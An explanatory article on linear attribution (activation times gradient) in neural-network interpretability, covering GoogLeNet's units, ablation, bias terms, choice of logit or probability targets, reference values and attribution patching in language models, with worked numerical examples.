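# Linear attribution of neuron effects and its use in visual interpretability interfaces

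## Units, activations and the question of what caused an output

Linear attribution estimates how much each internal part of a neural network contributed to a particular output. It multiplies how strongly the part responds to the input by how fast the output would rise if that response grew slightly. The method comes from interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) used it throughout a family of interactive displays for an image classifier, and researchers now apply modified versions to language models.

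Linear attribution is useful mostly because it takes little compute. A more direct way to find out what a part of a network does on a given input is to remove the part and run the network again, but testing every part this way would take a great many runs. Most of the debate about the method concerns how much accuracy is lost by estimating the effects instead.

### Inside an image classifier

A neural network is a calculation in layers. Each layer forms many weighted sums of the numbers that the previous layer produced and passes the results to the next. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the final layer gives mostly right answers. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers that the intermediate layers produce, so researchers have to investigate them afterwards.

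A *unit* is one of those internal numbers (many researchers say "neuron"), and its *activation* is the value it takes on a given input. Between the weighted sum and the activation, many networks apply a rectified linear unit, or *ReLU*, which keeps a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. Without a ReLU or another nonlinear function, a stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and anyone could read each input's contribution off its weight.

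The network behind the 2018 displays was GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built for an annual image-recognition contest and described in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, passes it through 22 layers of weights with a ReLU after every convolution, and produces 1,000 raw scores called *logits*, one for each class, such as "Labrador retriever". Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

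The convolutional layers, which do most of the computation, run the same detectors at every position of a grid laid over the image. A layer's activations form a block with three axes, which Olah and colleagues call a cube. Two axes give the position and the third gives the *channel*, meaning one detector run at every position. The layer called mixed4d has a grid of 14 by 14 positions and 528 channels, which makes 103,488 units. Neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart in the original image, but each unit draws on a much wider patch. In these terms, a floppy-ear detector is a channel, and a unit is that detector at a single position, such as the fifth row and eighth column.

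Olah and colleagues chose GoogLeNet because its units seem unusually meaningful to people, though they did not know why. Even in this favourable case, they found units that respond to a mixture of unrelated things, such as cats and cars.

Suppose the network receives a photograph of a dog and the Labrador logit is the highest. Which of the 103,488 units in mixed4d raised that logit, and by how much?

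### Firing, sensitivity and contribution

The obvious place to look is the list of activations, since it records what the network detected. The other obvious place is the *gradient*: for each unit, the rate at which the target changes when that unit's activation increases slightly. (The *target* is whichever single output number one wants to explain, here the Labrador logit.)

Backpropagation computes the gradient. The network first runs forwards and keeps all its intermediate values. A second pass starts at the target, whose rate of change with respect to itself is 1, and works back layer by layer. It multiplies by the weights along each route and adds up the routes that meet at a unit. At a ReLU, the rate passes through unchanged if the unit's output is positive and becomes zero otherwise. Training uses the same procedure to find out how an error depends on the weights, whereas here it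 is used to find out how the target depends on the activations.

One backward pass computes the gradient for every unit in the network. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of the technique, this takes less than six times as much computation as an ordinary run, and typically two to three times as much, plus memory for the stored values. The survey also reports timings for a formula from thermodynamics with 50 input variables. Backpropagation found all 50 rates of change in about twice the time of a single evaluation, while estimating them numerically from repeated evaluations took nearly 29 times as long as a single evaluation.

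A small invented network shows why neither list identifies what caused an output. One layer has three units: a floppy-ear detector with activation 3, a grass detector with activation 5, and a snout detector with activation 0, because a ball hides the dog's snout. The next layer has two units. A "dog head" unit computes ReLU(2 × ear + 3 × snout), which is 6. A "lawn" unit computes ReLU(grass − 7), which is 0 because 5 − 7 is negative. The Labrador logit is 1 + 2 × head + 4 × lawn, which is 13.

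Working backwards from the logit, we get a gradient of 2 for "dog head" and 4 for "lawn". The ear and snout detectors feed "dog head" with weights 2 and 3, so their gradients are 2 × 2 = 4 and 2 × 3 = 6. The grass detector affects the logit only through "lawn", which is inactive, so its gradient is 0. The last two columns of the table show what happens to the logit when we set each unit to zero and rerun the network.

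| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Logit with the unit at zero | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Grass | 5 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Snout | 0 | 6 | 13 | 0 |

Ranking the units by activation puts grass first, and ranking them by gradient puts the snout first. Neither contributed anything to this logit. (Activation times gradient gives 12, 0 and 0, which matches the last column exactly, though in a real network it often will not.)

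Trained networks do contain units like the grass detector. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) examined four channels of another image classifier, VGG-16, that all respond to buttons and keys. All four fired on photographs of remote controls. The researchers then traced the "remote control" score back through the network. They attributed a positive contribution to the two channels for round buttons, a negative one to a channel for keyboard layouts, and none to the fourth, channel 446, which was highly relevant to a different class, "typewriter keyboard". Their method divides a score among units in proportion to each one's part in the weighted sums, so its results are estimates too, and they did not check this particular finding by removing the channels.

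The same gap appears in language models. Researchers often study "features", which are weighted combinations of units learned by a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave features in Google's Gemma 2 models two scores. The input score measures how well the words that trigger a feature match the words its weights point to in the model's vocabulary, and the output score measures how much boosting the feature makes the model produce those words. Features rarely scored high on both. One that fired on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Discarding features with low output scores made steering the model's text by boosting features two to three times more effective. This is good evidence that what triggers a feature is a poor guide to its effect, but weaker evidence about what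 a feature contributed on any given text, because the output score comes from a large artificial boost on a neutral prompt.

Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, comes closer to identifying what caused an output by removing the same active feature in many contexts and recording how the logits change. Even when it is clear what activates a feature, its influence on the output can be weak or unexpected. Few features had a consistent effect across contexts, which is a good reason to examine contributions one input at a time.

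The snout detector is the opposite case. Its steep gradient means that the logit would have been higher had the snout been visible, but the snout is not visible in this photograph. The gradient is therefore useful for changing the output but much less useful for explaining it. Olah and colleagues make this distinction when they discuss how to group units for display. They would group by activations to show what the network detected, by gradient to show what would change its behaviour, and by attribution to show what caused its actual behaviour.

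### Ablation, the direct test

*Ablation* means setting a unit to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and recomputing the output. The last two columns of the table above show ablations. Ablation is the most direct test available of a unit's effect, because you observe what happens without the unit rather than estimating it.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, applied ablation to AlexNet, an older classifier they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. They removed whole channels, at every position and for every image. Removing one channel that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers the average by only about 0.06 points. Removing a channel that responds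 to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

These numbers bear on a dispute from the same year. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) had reported that a unit's selectivity for one class poorly predicts how much removing the unit hurts performance. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, the correlation was negative (−0.43). Zhou and colleagues found the same for overall accuracy, but they also found that selectivity predicts the damage to the worst-hit class fairly well. The two results are compatible because the disagreement was about which output to measure, and it makes little sense to ask how important a unit is without specifying that output.

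Ablation requires one rerun per unit. For mixed4d that is 103,488 reruns per photograph, and for the outputs of all nine of GoogLeNet's main modules together it is about 1.2 million. Szegedy and colleagues designed their networks around a budget of 1.5 billion multiplications and additions per run, so ablating every unit in mixed4d takes roughly 155 trillion. Current hardware can manage this for a single image, but it is much less practical for thousands of images, for a display that has to respond as the user moves a cursor, or for a language model in which a single run already takes a lot of computation. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the same comparison for a network's inputs. Methods that alter the inputs need at least as many runs as there are inputs, while gradient methods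 need one pass or a few. They argue that attribution to internal components relies on the same techniques, so gradient methods need fewer runs there too.

### From pixels to hidden units

Before 2018, researchers who used gradients as explanations mostly applied them to pixels. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel of an image and kept the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. The result is a *pixel saliency map*, in which the brightest pixels are those where a small change would alter the score most. Computing the map takes a single backward pass.

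Such maps locate objects fairly well. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to draw boxes around objects in a contest, although their network had never seen a box in training. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4% of the test images. The winning entry, which was trained with boxes, failed on 29.9%, but the fully supervised method that Simonyan's group had entered the year before failed on 50.0%.

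A saliency map highlights regions of an image without showing what the network recognised in them. Achtibat and colleagues give the example of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The map highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and red stripe, but cannot show whether their colour or shape mattered. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) offers the general hypothesis that attribution methods show which parts of an image a model uses but leave people to guess what it detects there. This criticism seems right for pixel maps, but it applies less to attribution in general, because an output can instead be attributed to hidden units, each of which detects something.

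Some experimental evidence supports switching from pixel maps to explanations built from hidden channels. Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the image, and asked people to judge from an explanation whether the border had influenced a prediction. Some people saw pixel maps from integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. They spotted the border's influence 53.7% of the time and correctly ruled it out 49.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, yet they were more confident than any other group. With channel explanations, the figures were 89.1% and 72.6%. The study doesn't isolate the effect of using channels, because those explanations also included example images showing what each channel responds to. Participants also rated the channel explanations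 the least clear of all. Grad-CAM, which produces coarser heatmaps, did better than integrated gradients, at 74.9% and 52.6%.

Olah and colleagues had also objected that a pixel depends on its neighbours for its meaning, changes with brightness and contrast, and is far removed from concepts such as a dog breed. The usual saliency map also covers only one class at a time. They proposed asking whether the floppy ear detected at a certain position mattered for "Labrador retriever", rather than whether the colour of a pixel there did. The drawback is that one must know what each unit detects. They relied on *feature visualization*, which synthesises images that strongly excite a chosen unit, but a unit that responds to both cats and cars has no single clear meaning for those images to show.

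Olah and colleagues give the formula in a footnote to their article. Zhang and colleagues list an earlier method, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues in 2017, that multiplies gradients by values for a network's inputs. Olah and colleagues applied the same idea to hidden units, called it "a fairly simple method", and wrote that they could easily substitute essentially any other. Their article was about the displays. They thought that none of the attribution methods then available was clearly right, and they expected the displays to improve as better methods were developed.

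## Scoring one unit by activation times gradient

The formula in the footnote of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* comes from elementary calculus. Take one layer of a network, write h₁, h₂, …, hₙ for the activations of its units and y for the target. Everything above the layer is then a function that turns the activations into y. Close to the current activations this function is almost linear, so if each activation changes by a small amount dᵢ, the target changes by roughly

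g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ,

where gᵢ is the gradient for unit i. Mathematicians call this a first-order Taylor approximation.

Removing unit i means moving its activation from hᵢ to zero and leaving the others alone, so dᵢ is −hᵢ and every other change is zero. The approximation then predicts that y falls by

hᵢ × gᵢ.

This product is the unit's *attribution score*. (Zero is only one possible reference value. With another value r, the same argument gives (hᵢ − r) × gᵢ.)

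The score assumes that the gradient stays constant as the activation goes to zero, which is a weak assumption because this is rarely a small change. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give an exact formula for comparison. They state it for a network's inputs, but it works equally well for hidden units. The true fall is the activation times the average gradient as that activation alone moves between zero and its actual value. The score uses the gradient at the actual value instead of this average, so it is exact whenever the two are equal.

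### Procedure and cost

Scoring a layer takes four steps:

1. Run the network forwards on the input and store the activations.
2. Choose the target, a single number such as the Labrador logit.
3. Run backpropagation from the target down to the layer, which gives a gradient for every unit in it.
4. Multiply each unit's activation by its gradient.

The fourth step takes one multiplication per unit, so scoring every unit in mixed4d takes about as much computation as two or three ordinary runs, whereas ablation needs one run per unit.

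The advantage shrinks if you want to explain many outputs, because one ablation shows how all 1,000 logits change, whereas one backward pass covers a single target. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* explains that the computation needed for backpropagation grows in proportion to the number of outputs. Scoring mixed4d for every class would take 1,000 backward passes, or as much computation as 2,000 to 3,000 runs, which is still far less than ablating every unit would take.

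Researchers who study language models use the estimate for the same reason. *AtP* (2024) says a state-of-the-art model may have billions of components, and scores all of them for a pair of prompts with two forward passes and one backward pass. The second forward pass runs on the other prompt and supplies the reference values. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) uses a first-order estimate to choose which neurons to alter. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) starts from the linear estimate and corrects it with a limited number of exact measurements.

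### Positive and negative scores

Removing a unit with a positive score should lower the target, and removing one with a negative score should raise it. A ReLU never produces a negative activation, so the score has the same sign as the gradient.

A unit can therefore be very active and still contribute negatively to the output. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, stress this point because a list of activations does not show it. They also warn against inferring the sign of a unit's contribution from its own outgoing weights. A unit with a negative weight to a second unit gets a positive score if the second unit lowers the target.

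The same channel can raise the output at some positions in an image and lower it at others. Melander and colleagues summed each channel's positive and negative contributions separately in ResNet-50, another image classifier. In early layers, channels with large positive sums tended to have large negative sums too. This link was weaker in later layers, where more channels had mainly positive or mainly negative contributions. They measured contributions with integrated gradients because they consider the plain product of activation and gradient prone to noise, so the finding may not apply exactly to the scores described here. It suggests that large positive and negative contributions can cancel in a channel's total, especially in early layers.

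### A worked example

Suppose that the part of a network above some layer computes

y = 2h₁ + ReLU(h₂ + h₃ − 3).

The −3 is a *bias*, a constant that training adjusts along with the weights. Let the activations be 2, 1 and 3. The sum inside the ReLU is 1, so y = 4 + 1 = 5. The ReLU is active, so the gradients are 2, 1 and 1.

| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Score | y with the unit at zero | Fall in y |
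|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| h₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| h₃ | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The scores for h₁ and h₂ match the ablations, but the score for h₃ is three times too large. As h₃ drops from 3 towards zero, the sum inside the ReLU reaches zero when h₃ is 2, and lowering h₃ further has no effect. The gradient is 1 for the first third of the distance and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3, and 3 × 1/3 gives the true fall of 1.

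A second discrepancy is that the scores add up to 8, while y is 5. The difference comes from the bias, which enters the active ReLU with a gradient of 1 and so contributes −3. The bias has no score because it does not belong to any unit.

### An estimate of ablation or a share of the output

These two discrepancies correspond to two easily confused ways of reading a score. You can read the 3 for h₃ as a prediction that removing h₃ will lower y by 3, or as h₃'s share in a sum that makes up y. The prediction is wrong, but the share is defensible because h₃ did add 3 to a sum from which the bias then subtracted 3.

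No set of scores can satisfy both readings here. Removing either h₂ or h₃ lowers y by 1, but removing both also lowers y by only 1, because removing either one already brings the ReLU's output to zero. Scores of 1 and 1 would match the effect of removing each unit alone, but their sum of 2 would overstate the effect of removing both. For the same reason, the three ablation effects in the table add up to 6 rather than 5.

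Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this for five ways of scoring inputs, including gradient times input, integrated gradients and removing one input at a time. These methods correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of inputs only when the model behaves linearly, because one number per input can't describe how inputs interact.

They also showed the difference in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They ranked the pixels of one image by the effect of removing each pixel alone, and again by integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the change in output between a blank image and the real one. Then they deleted pixels in the order of each ranking. At first the output changed faster under the single-removal ranking, but after about 20 pixels the integrated-gradients ranking had the larger effect. The better ranking depended on how many pixels they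 removed, so neither is the single correct list of important pixels.

### When everything above the layer is linear

If y is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant b, the gradient of y with respect to each activation hᵢ is its weight wᵢ, so the unit's score is wᵢhᵢ. Removing the unit lowers y by exactly that amount, and the scores of all the units add up to y − b.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two investments, in which the final capital is 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the final capital is $115,000. The scores, $105,000 and $10,000, add up to this total, and each is the amount you would lose by not making that investment.

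In GoogLeNet, the logits are a linear function of the activations at only one module, mixed5b, the last of the main modules. After mixed5b, the network averages each channel over all positions and computes the logits as weighted sums of the averages. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) uses the same score to label maps of many activations at once. It notes that contributions at mixed5b are straightforward for this reason, and it uses the linear approximation for earlier layers.

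### Why the scores of a layer can add up to the output

The second reading survives in a much wider class of networks. Suppose that the part of the network above a layer contains only weighted sums and ReLUs, with no biases. If you double all the layer's activations, every weighted sum above them doubles, every ReLU output doubles, and so does y. The same goes for any positive factor k:

y(kh₁, …, khₙ) = k × y(h₁, …, hₙ).

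Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k to 1 turns the left side into h₁g₁ + … + hₙgₙ, the sum of the scores, and the right side into y. This is Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove the result for the inputs of a ReLU network without biases. The result also applies to a hidden layer, because the layers above it form a smaller network of the same kind.

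This tells us nothing about whether individual scores predict ablation. To see why, replace the bias in the worked example with a fourth unit that has an activation of 3 and a weight of −1:

y = 2h₁ + ReLU(h₂ + h₃ − h₄).

The target is still 5, and the scores of 4, 1, 3 and −3 add up to it. But removing h₃ lowers y by only 1, while its score is 3. A correct total is therefore a useful check that the code computes gradients properly, but it is not evidence that any one score is a good estimate of what the unit does.

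### What biases do to the sum

Real networks have biases, which Srinivas and Fleuret bring into the theorem by treating each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The output then equals the sum of input times gradient plus the sum of bias times gradient. They explain that the second sum is needed because a linear function of n inputs has n + 1 parameters, the weights and a constant, and a list of n scores has no place for the constant.

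*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) extends this to hidden layers. For any layer, the output equals the sum of that layer's scores plus the sum of bias times gradient over all biases in later layers. In the worked example, this is 8 − 3 = 5.

The bias terms can be large. For a photograph of a gazelle, ResNet-50's score for the class "gazelle" was 18.3, but the unit scores in most layers added up to a very different total, which was negative in many layers. Grabska-Barwińska then gradually shrank all the biases to zero while retraining the network, which retained more than 99% of its performance. In the retrained network, the output was 20.2, and the scores in every layer added up to that value.

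Much of the bias in ResNet-50 comes from batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales activations using statistics gathered in training. The original GoogLeNet does not use it, and Grabska-Barwińska found that setting all of GoogLeNet's biases to zero, with no retraining, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Without biases, the outputs were close to the original ones multiplied by a factor below 1. This scaling keeps the ranking of the classes but shrinks the logits, so the small drop in accuracy doesn't mean that GoogLeNet's unit scores nearly add up to the logit.

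Srinivas and Fleuret think an explanation should account for the whole output, including the constant that activation times gradient leaves out, and they build heatmaps that include the bias terms. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) criticize activation times gradient because a layer's scores do not add up to the output. Their example is a network that outputs max(y − 1, 0), where y is the only unit in its layer. If y is 1.1, the output is 0.1 but the score is 1.1, eleven times as large.

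Grabska-Barwińska disagrees, at least about heatmaps. Removing the biases from ResNet-50 made maps of positive and negative evidence more accurate, but it barely improved the best heatmaps of which regions matter. In VGG-16, maps built from hidden-unit scores picked out the important regions better than maps built from bias terms did, at every layer. This evidence seems convincing for heatmaps, where only the relative sizes of the scores matter. It doesn't justify quoting a score as a percentage of the logit, because the three units in the worked example would then be responsible for 80%, 20% and 60% of the output, which adds up to 160%.

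### Earlier uses of the product

Some researchers arrived at activation times gradient while looking for a substitute for ablation that needs less compute, and others while looking for a way to divide an output into contributions.

The first route began in network pruning, which deletes units a network doesn't need. Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this directly required a full pass through the training set for each unit. To avoid this, they imagined a gate that multiplies each unit's activation by a number α, where 1 leaves the unit as it is and 0 removes it, and estimated relevance from the derivative of the error with respect to α at α = 1. By the chain rule, their estimate is the unit's activation times the gradient of the error, with a minus sign. They also noted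 that large outgoing weights are a poor guide to relevance, since their effects may cancel out or reach units close to saturation.

The estimate came back into use decades later. *AtP* traces its version to two 2016 papers on making image classifiers run faster, one by Figurnov and colleagues and the other by Molchanov and colleagues.

The second route was layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. Like the method of Achtibat and colleagues, it works backwards from the output score, dividing it among units in proportion to their contributions to the weighted sums. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) showed that in a ReLU network this gives input times gradient if the sums include the biases. Each step divides by the activation that the previous step multiplied by, so the two cancel. This leaves the starting activation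 times the product of the weights along each active path, and those products add up to the gradient. In the worked example, the ReLU has a value of 1 and h₃ contributes 3 to it, so h₃ again receives (3/1) × 1 = 3.

Shrikumar and colleagues also described the product for pixels as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero, which is the pruning argument applied to images. They found that it gave much better saliency maps than the gradient alone, though they presented it mainly as a baseline for their own method, DeepLIFT. Ancona and colleagues point out that some of the improvement may be only apparent, because the product multiplies the gradient by the image, and a sharp image can make the map look sharp.

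## Choosing the output, the reference value and the gradient

Two people can score the same unit on the same photograph and get very different numbers without either making a mistake. One may have explained a logit and the other a probability. They may have compared the activation with different reference values, or one may have altered the gradient to get a cleaner map.

### Logits and probabilities

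*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* used logits as the target rather than the probability of the winning class, although people who use a classifier mostly see probabilities. A small example shows the reason for using logits.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, with logits of 4 and 0, and a single unit supplies all of the 4. Softmax gives the first class a probability p of e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or 0.98. For the logit, the unit's score is 4, and removing the unit lowers the logit by 4. For the probability, the gradient has an extra factor of p(1 − p), which is about 0.018 here, so the unit's score is 4 × 0.018 = 0.07. But removing the unit leaves both logits at 0 and lowers the probability to 0.50, a fall of 0.48, which is nearly seven times the score.

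The error grows with the network's confidence. If the unit had supplied a logit of 8, making the network almost certain, its score on the probability would be only 0.003, although removing it would lower the probability by about 0.50.

With more than two classes, a unit's score on the probability of class c is

p_c × (score on logit c − average score over all logits),

where the average weights each class by its probability. The factor p_c is the same for every unit, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The subtraction does affect it, and for a good reason. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a unit that raises all 1,000 logits by 2 has no influence on the classification. It still scores 2 on the Labrador logit, whereas its score on the probability is correctly zero.

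*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, reports both logits and probabilities because each has advantages. Probabilities separate changes in the chosen answer from changes that affect the whole vocabulary. They also make models with different logit scales comparable and roughly indicate where an answer ranks in the vocabulary. Logits better reveal components that suppress an answer, since a low logit and an average one can both give a probability close to zero.

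Some experimental evidence supports this last point. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". They examined its attention heads, the components that carry information from one word's position to another. Earlier research had identified two heads that work against the right answer, "Mary". Zhang and Nanda replaced each head's output with its value from another sentence and reran the model, averaging over 500 prompts. They detected only one of the two heads when they measured the probability of the right name, but both when they measured a difference of logits. They reran the model instead of using a gradient approximation, so the probability can hide a negative effect even when the effect is computed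 exactly.

### Why this class and not that one

If the question is why the network chose "Labrador retriever" over "tiger cat", the most suitable target is the Labrador logit minus the tiger cat logit. Softmax divides every class's exponential by the same sum, and that sum cancels when you compare two classes:

log(p_a / p_b) = z_a − z_b,

where z_a and z_b are the logits. The difference therefore measures the odds between the two classes without the flattening that affects a probability near 0 or 1. Anything that raises both logits equally also cancels. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so a unit's score on this target is its score on one logit minus its score on the other.

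The code released with *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* includes an example that divides the activity in layer mixed4d for a picture of a dog and a cat into six groups, then scores each group on the logits for "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". One group scores 0.71 on "Labrador retriever" and 0.68 on "tiger cat", so it supports both classes almost equally. Another scores −1.20 and −1.98, so it lowers both logits but favours the Labrador over the cat by 0.78. The separate scores are worth keeping alongside the difference, which doesn't show whether a group supported one class or opposed the other.

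In *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of work done at the AI company Anthropic, Nanda recommends the logit difference for similar reasons. When GPT-2 small chooses between "Mary" and "John", some of its components only establish that the next word should be a name. These components should favour both names about equally, so taking the difference cancels their effects and leaves those of the components that decide which name it is.

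Nanda also warns against using the log-probability of a single answer. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, if the logit of "Rome" is 100 and all other logits are 0, the log-probability of "Paris" is −100. Lowering the logit of "Rome" to 0 raises that log-probability to about −11, although the logit of "Paris" is still 0. The difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Berlin" stays at zero.

Logit differences also have problems. "John" is a more common word than "Mary", and Nanda found that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small contributed about 1 in favour of "John", when the total difference in the example was only about 3. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the names exchanged cancels this bias. A harder problem is that damaging the model can appear to move it towards the right answer. If one prompt gives a difference of −3 and the other gives +3, setting all the logits to zero gives a difference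 of 0, which is halfway to the right answer even though the logits no longer contain any information.

Zhang and Nanda also tested the KL divergence, which measures how far the whole probability distribution has moved from the one the model originally produced. It makes sense for reruns, but it fails as the target of a linear estimate made at the original run. The divergence there is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is zero and every unit gets a score of zero.

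Some interfaces need the effect on every class. The maps in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* label each cell with the class it most supports, which requires comparing all 1,000 logits. To avoid 1,000 backward passes, the code released with the maps takes the activations at one position in an image, treats them as a small change to the layer, and calculates how that change would alter all the logits at once. This gives the same linear estimate for one position and every class, which suits the atlas because it samples one position from each of a million images.

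### Zero, the average or another input

To score a unit, we also have to choose a reference value r to compare its activation h with. The score is (h − r) × g, which estimates how far the target would fall if the activation moved from h to r. Changing r doesn't require another backward pass, because the gradient g at the actual input stays the same.

The invented example from earlier used a floppy-ear detector, a grass detector and a snout detector on a photograph of a dog with a ball hiding its snout. Suppose each detector's activation averages 1 over many photographs. Suppose also that a second photograph, of the same dog on a bare floor without the ball, produces activations of 3 for the ear, 0 for grass and 2 for the snout.

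| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Score against zero | Score against the average | Score against the second photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 3 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Grass | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Snout | 0 | 6 | 0 | −6 | −12 |

With zero as the reference, the score estimates what the unit contributed by detecting something. The snout detector found nothing, so it gets nothing.

With the average as the reference, the score estimates how much the unit's departure from its usual level affected the logit. The ear still counts in favour of "Labrador retriever", though less than before, since some ear activity is normal. The snout now counts against it, because the logit is lower than it would be with average snout activity. Many people would want an explanation to include such missing evidence, which a zero reference can never supply for an inactive ReLU unit. The score depends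 on which photographs are averaged. Averaging over dogs makes it reflect what distinguishes this dog from other dogs, while averaging over all kinds of images makes it partly reflect what distinguishes dogs from everything else.

With the second photograph as the reference, the scores explain the difference between the two images' logits, 13 and 25. The ears are equally visible in both images, so their score is zero, even if the network relies on them heavily. The hidden snout accounts for the whole difference of 12.

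Zero is a natural choice for ReLU units, because an inactive ReLU passes nothing on to the next layer. For many other units, zero has no such special role. Suppose you add 10 to the activation of a unit without a ReLU on every input, and adjust the next layer's biases to compensate. The network's outputs and gradients stay the same, but the unit's score against zero changes by 10 times its gradient. Its score against the average doesn't change, because the average also rises by 10. A score that depends on an arbitrary offset can't reveal much about what the unit does. You can't shift a ReLU unit in this way and still have a ReLU, because its lowest value is fixed at zero. You can only rescale it, which doesn't change activation times gradient, since doubling the activation and halving the outgoing weights halves the gradient.

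In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled than zero because an activation of zero has no special meaning. They are writing about language models, where the outputs of attention heads can be positive or negative. Their argument is weaker for GoogLeNet, because the layers covered by the 2018 displays consist of ReLU outputs, which are never negative. The choice also matters little for a detector of something rare, since its average is close to zero, but it matters more for a detector that is active in almost every image.

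Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer to take the reference value from a second input rather than use zero or an average. Zeros and averages can produce combinations of activations that never occur in normal use, and the network's response to them may not reveal much about how it normally works. A linear estimate has the same problem even though it doesn't run the network on these combinations, because it estimates what would happen if someone did.

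### From a second input to attribution patching

The last column of the table is based on *activation patching*, an experiment that runs a network on two inputs, copies a unit's activation from one run into the other, and recomputes the output. *Attribution patching* estimates the result with a linear approximation.

Nanda starts with two prompts that differ in one word. The "clean" prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". In the "corrupted" prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer should be "John". The target is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If copying one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run greatly increases the target, that activation carries information about who receives the bag.

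Copying changes the activation by (clean activation − corrupted activation). Multiplying this change by the rate at which the target responds to it gives

(clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient on the corrupted run.

This is the general score with the corrupted activation as the reference value, except that the gradient now comes from the corrupted run, into which one copies the clean activations. A forward pass on the clean prompt to record its activations, plus a forward and a backward pass on the corrupted prompt, give the estimate for every unit in the model. For a component whose activation consists of many numbers, such as an attention head, one adds up the products.

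Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so attribution patching takes roughly as much computation as four runs of the model. GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family, has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head separately at each position of a 100-word prompt takes 120,000 runs, or about 30,000 times as much computation. Nanda concedes that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would patch larger parts first and look more closely only at those that matter. Nanda presents attribution patching as a quick way to find candidates for proper experiments. A later section covers its accuracy.

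We can also copy activations in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, using the gradient on the clean run. This shows which activations the model needs for the behaviour, whereas copying clean activations into the corrupted run shows which ones are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components, A and B, that feed a third. Suppose both have activation 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. We can write the output as ReLU(A + B − 1) if it requires both, and as 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B) if either is enough.

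| What the output requires | Score for A, copying clean into corrupted | Score for A, copying corrupted into clean |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 0 | 1 |
| Either A or B | 1 | 0 |

In all four cases, the linear estimate exactly matches the result of copying the activation and recomputing the output. A score of zero in one direction is therefore no reason to dismiss a component. Anyone who reports such a score should state its direction.

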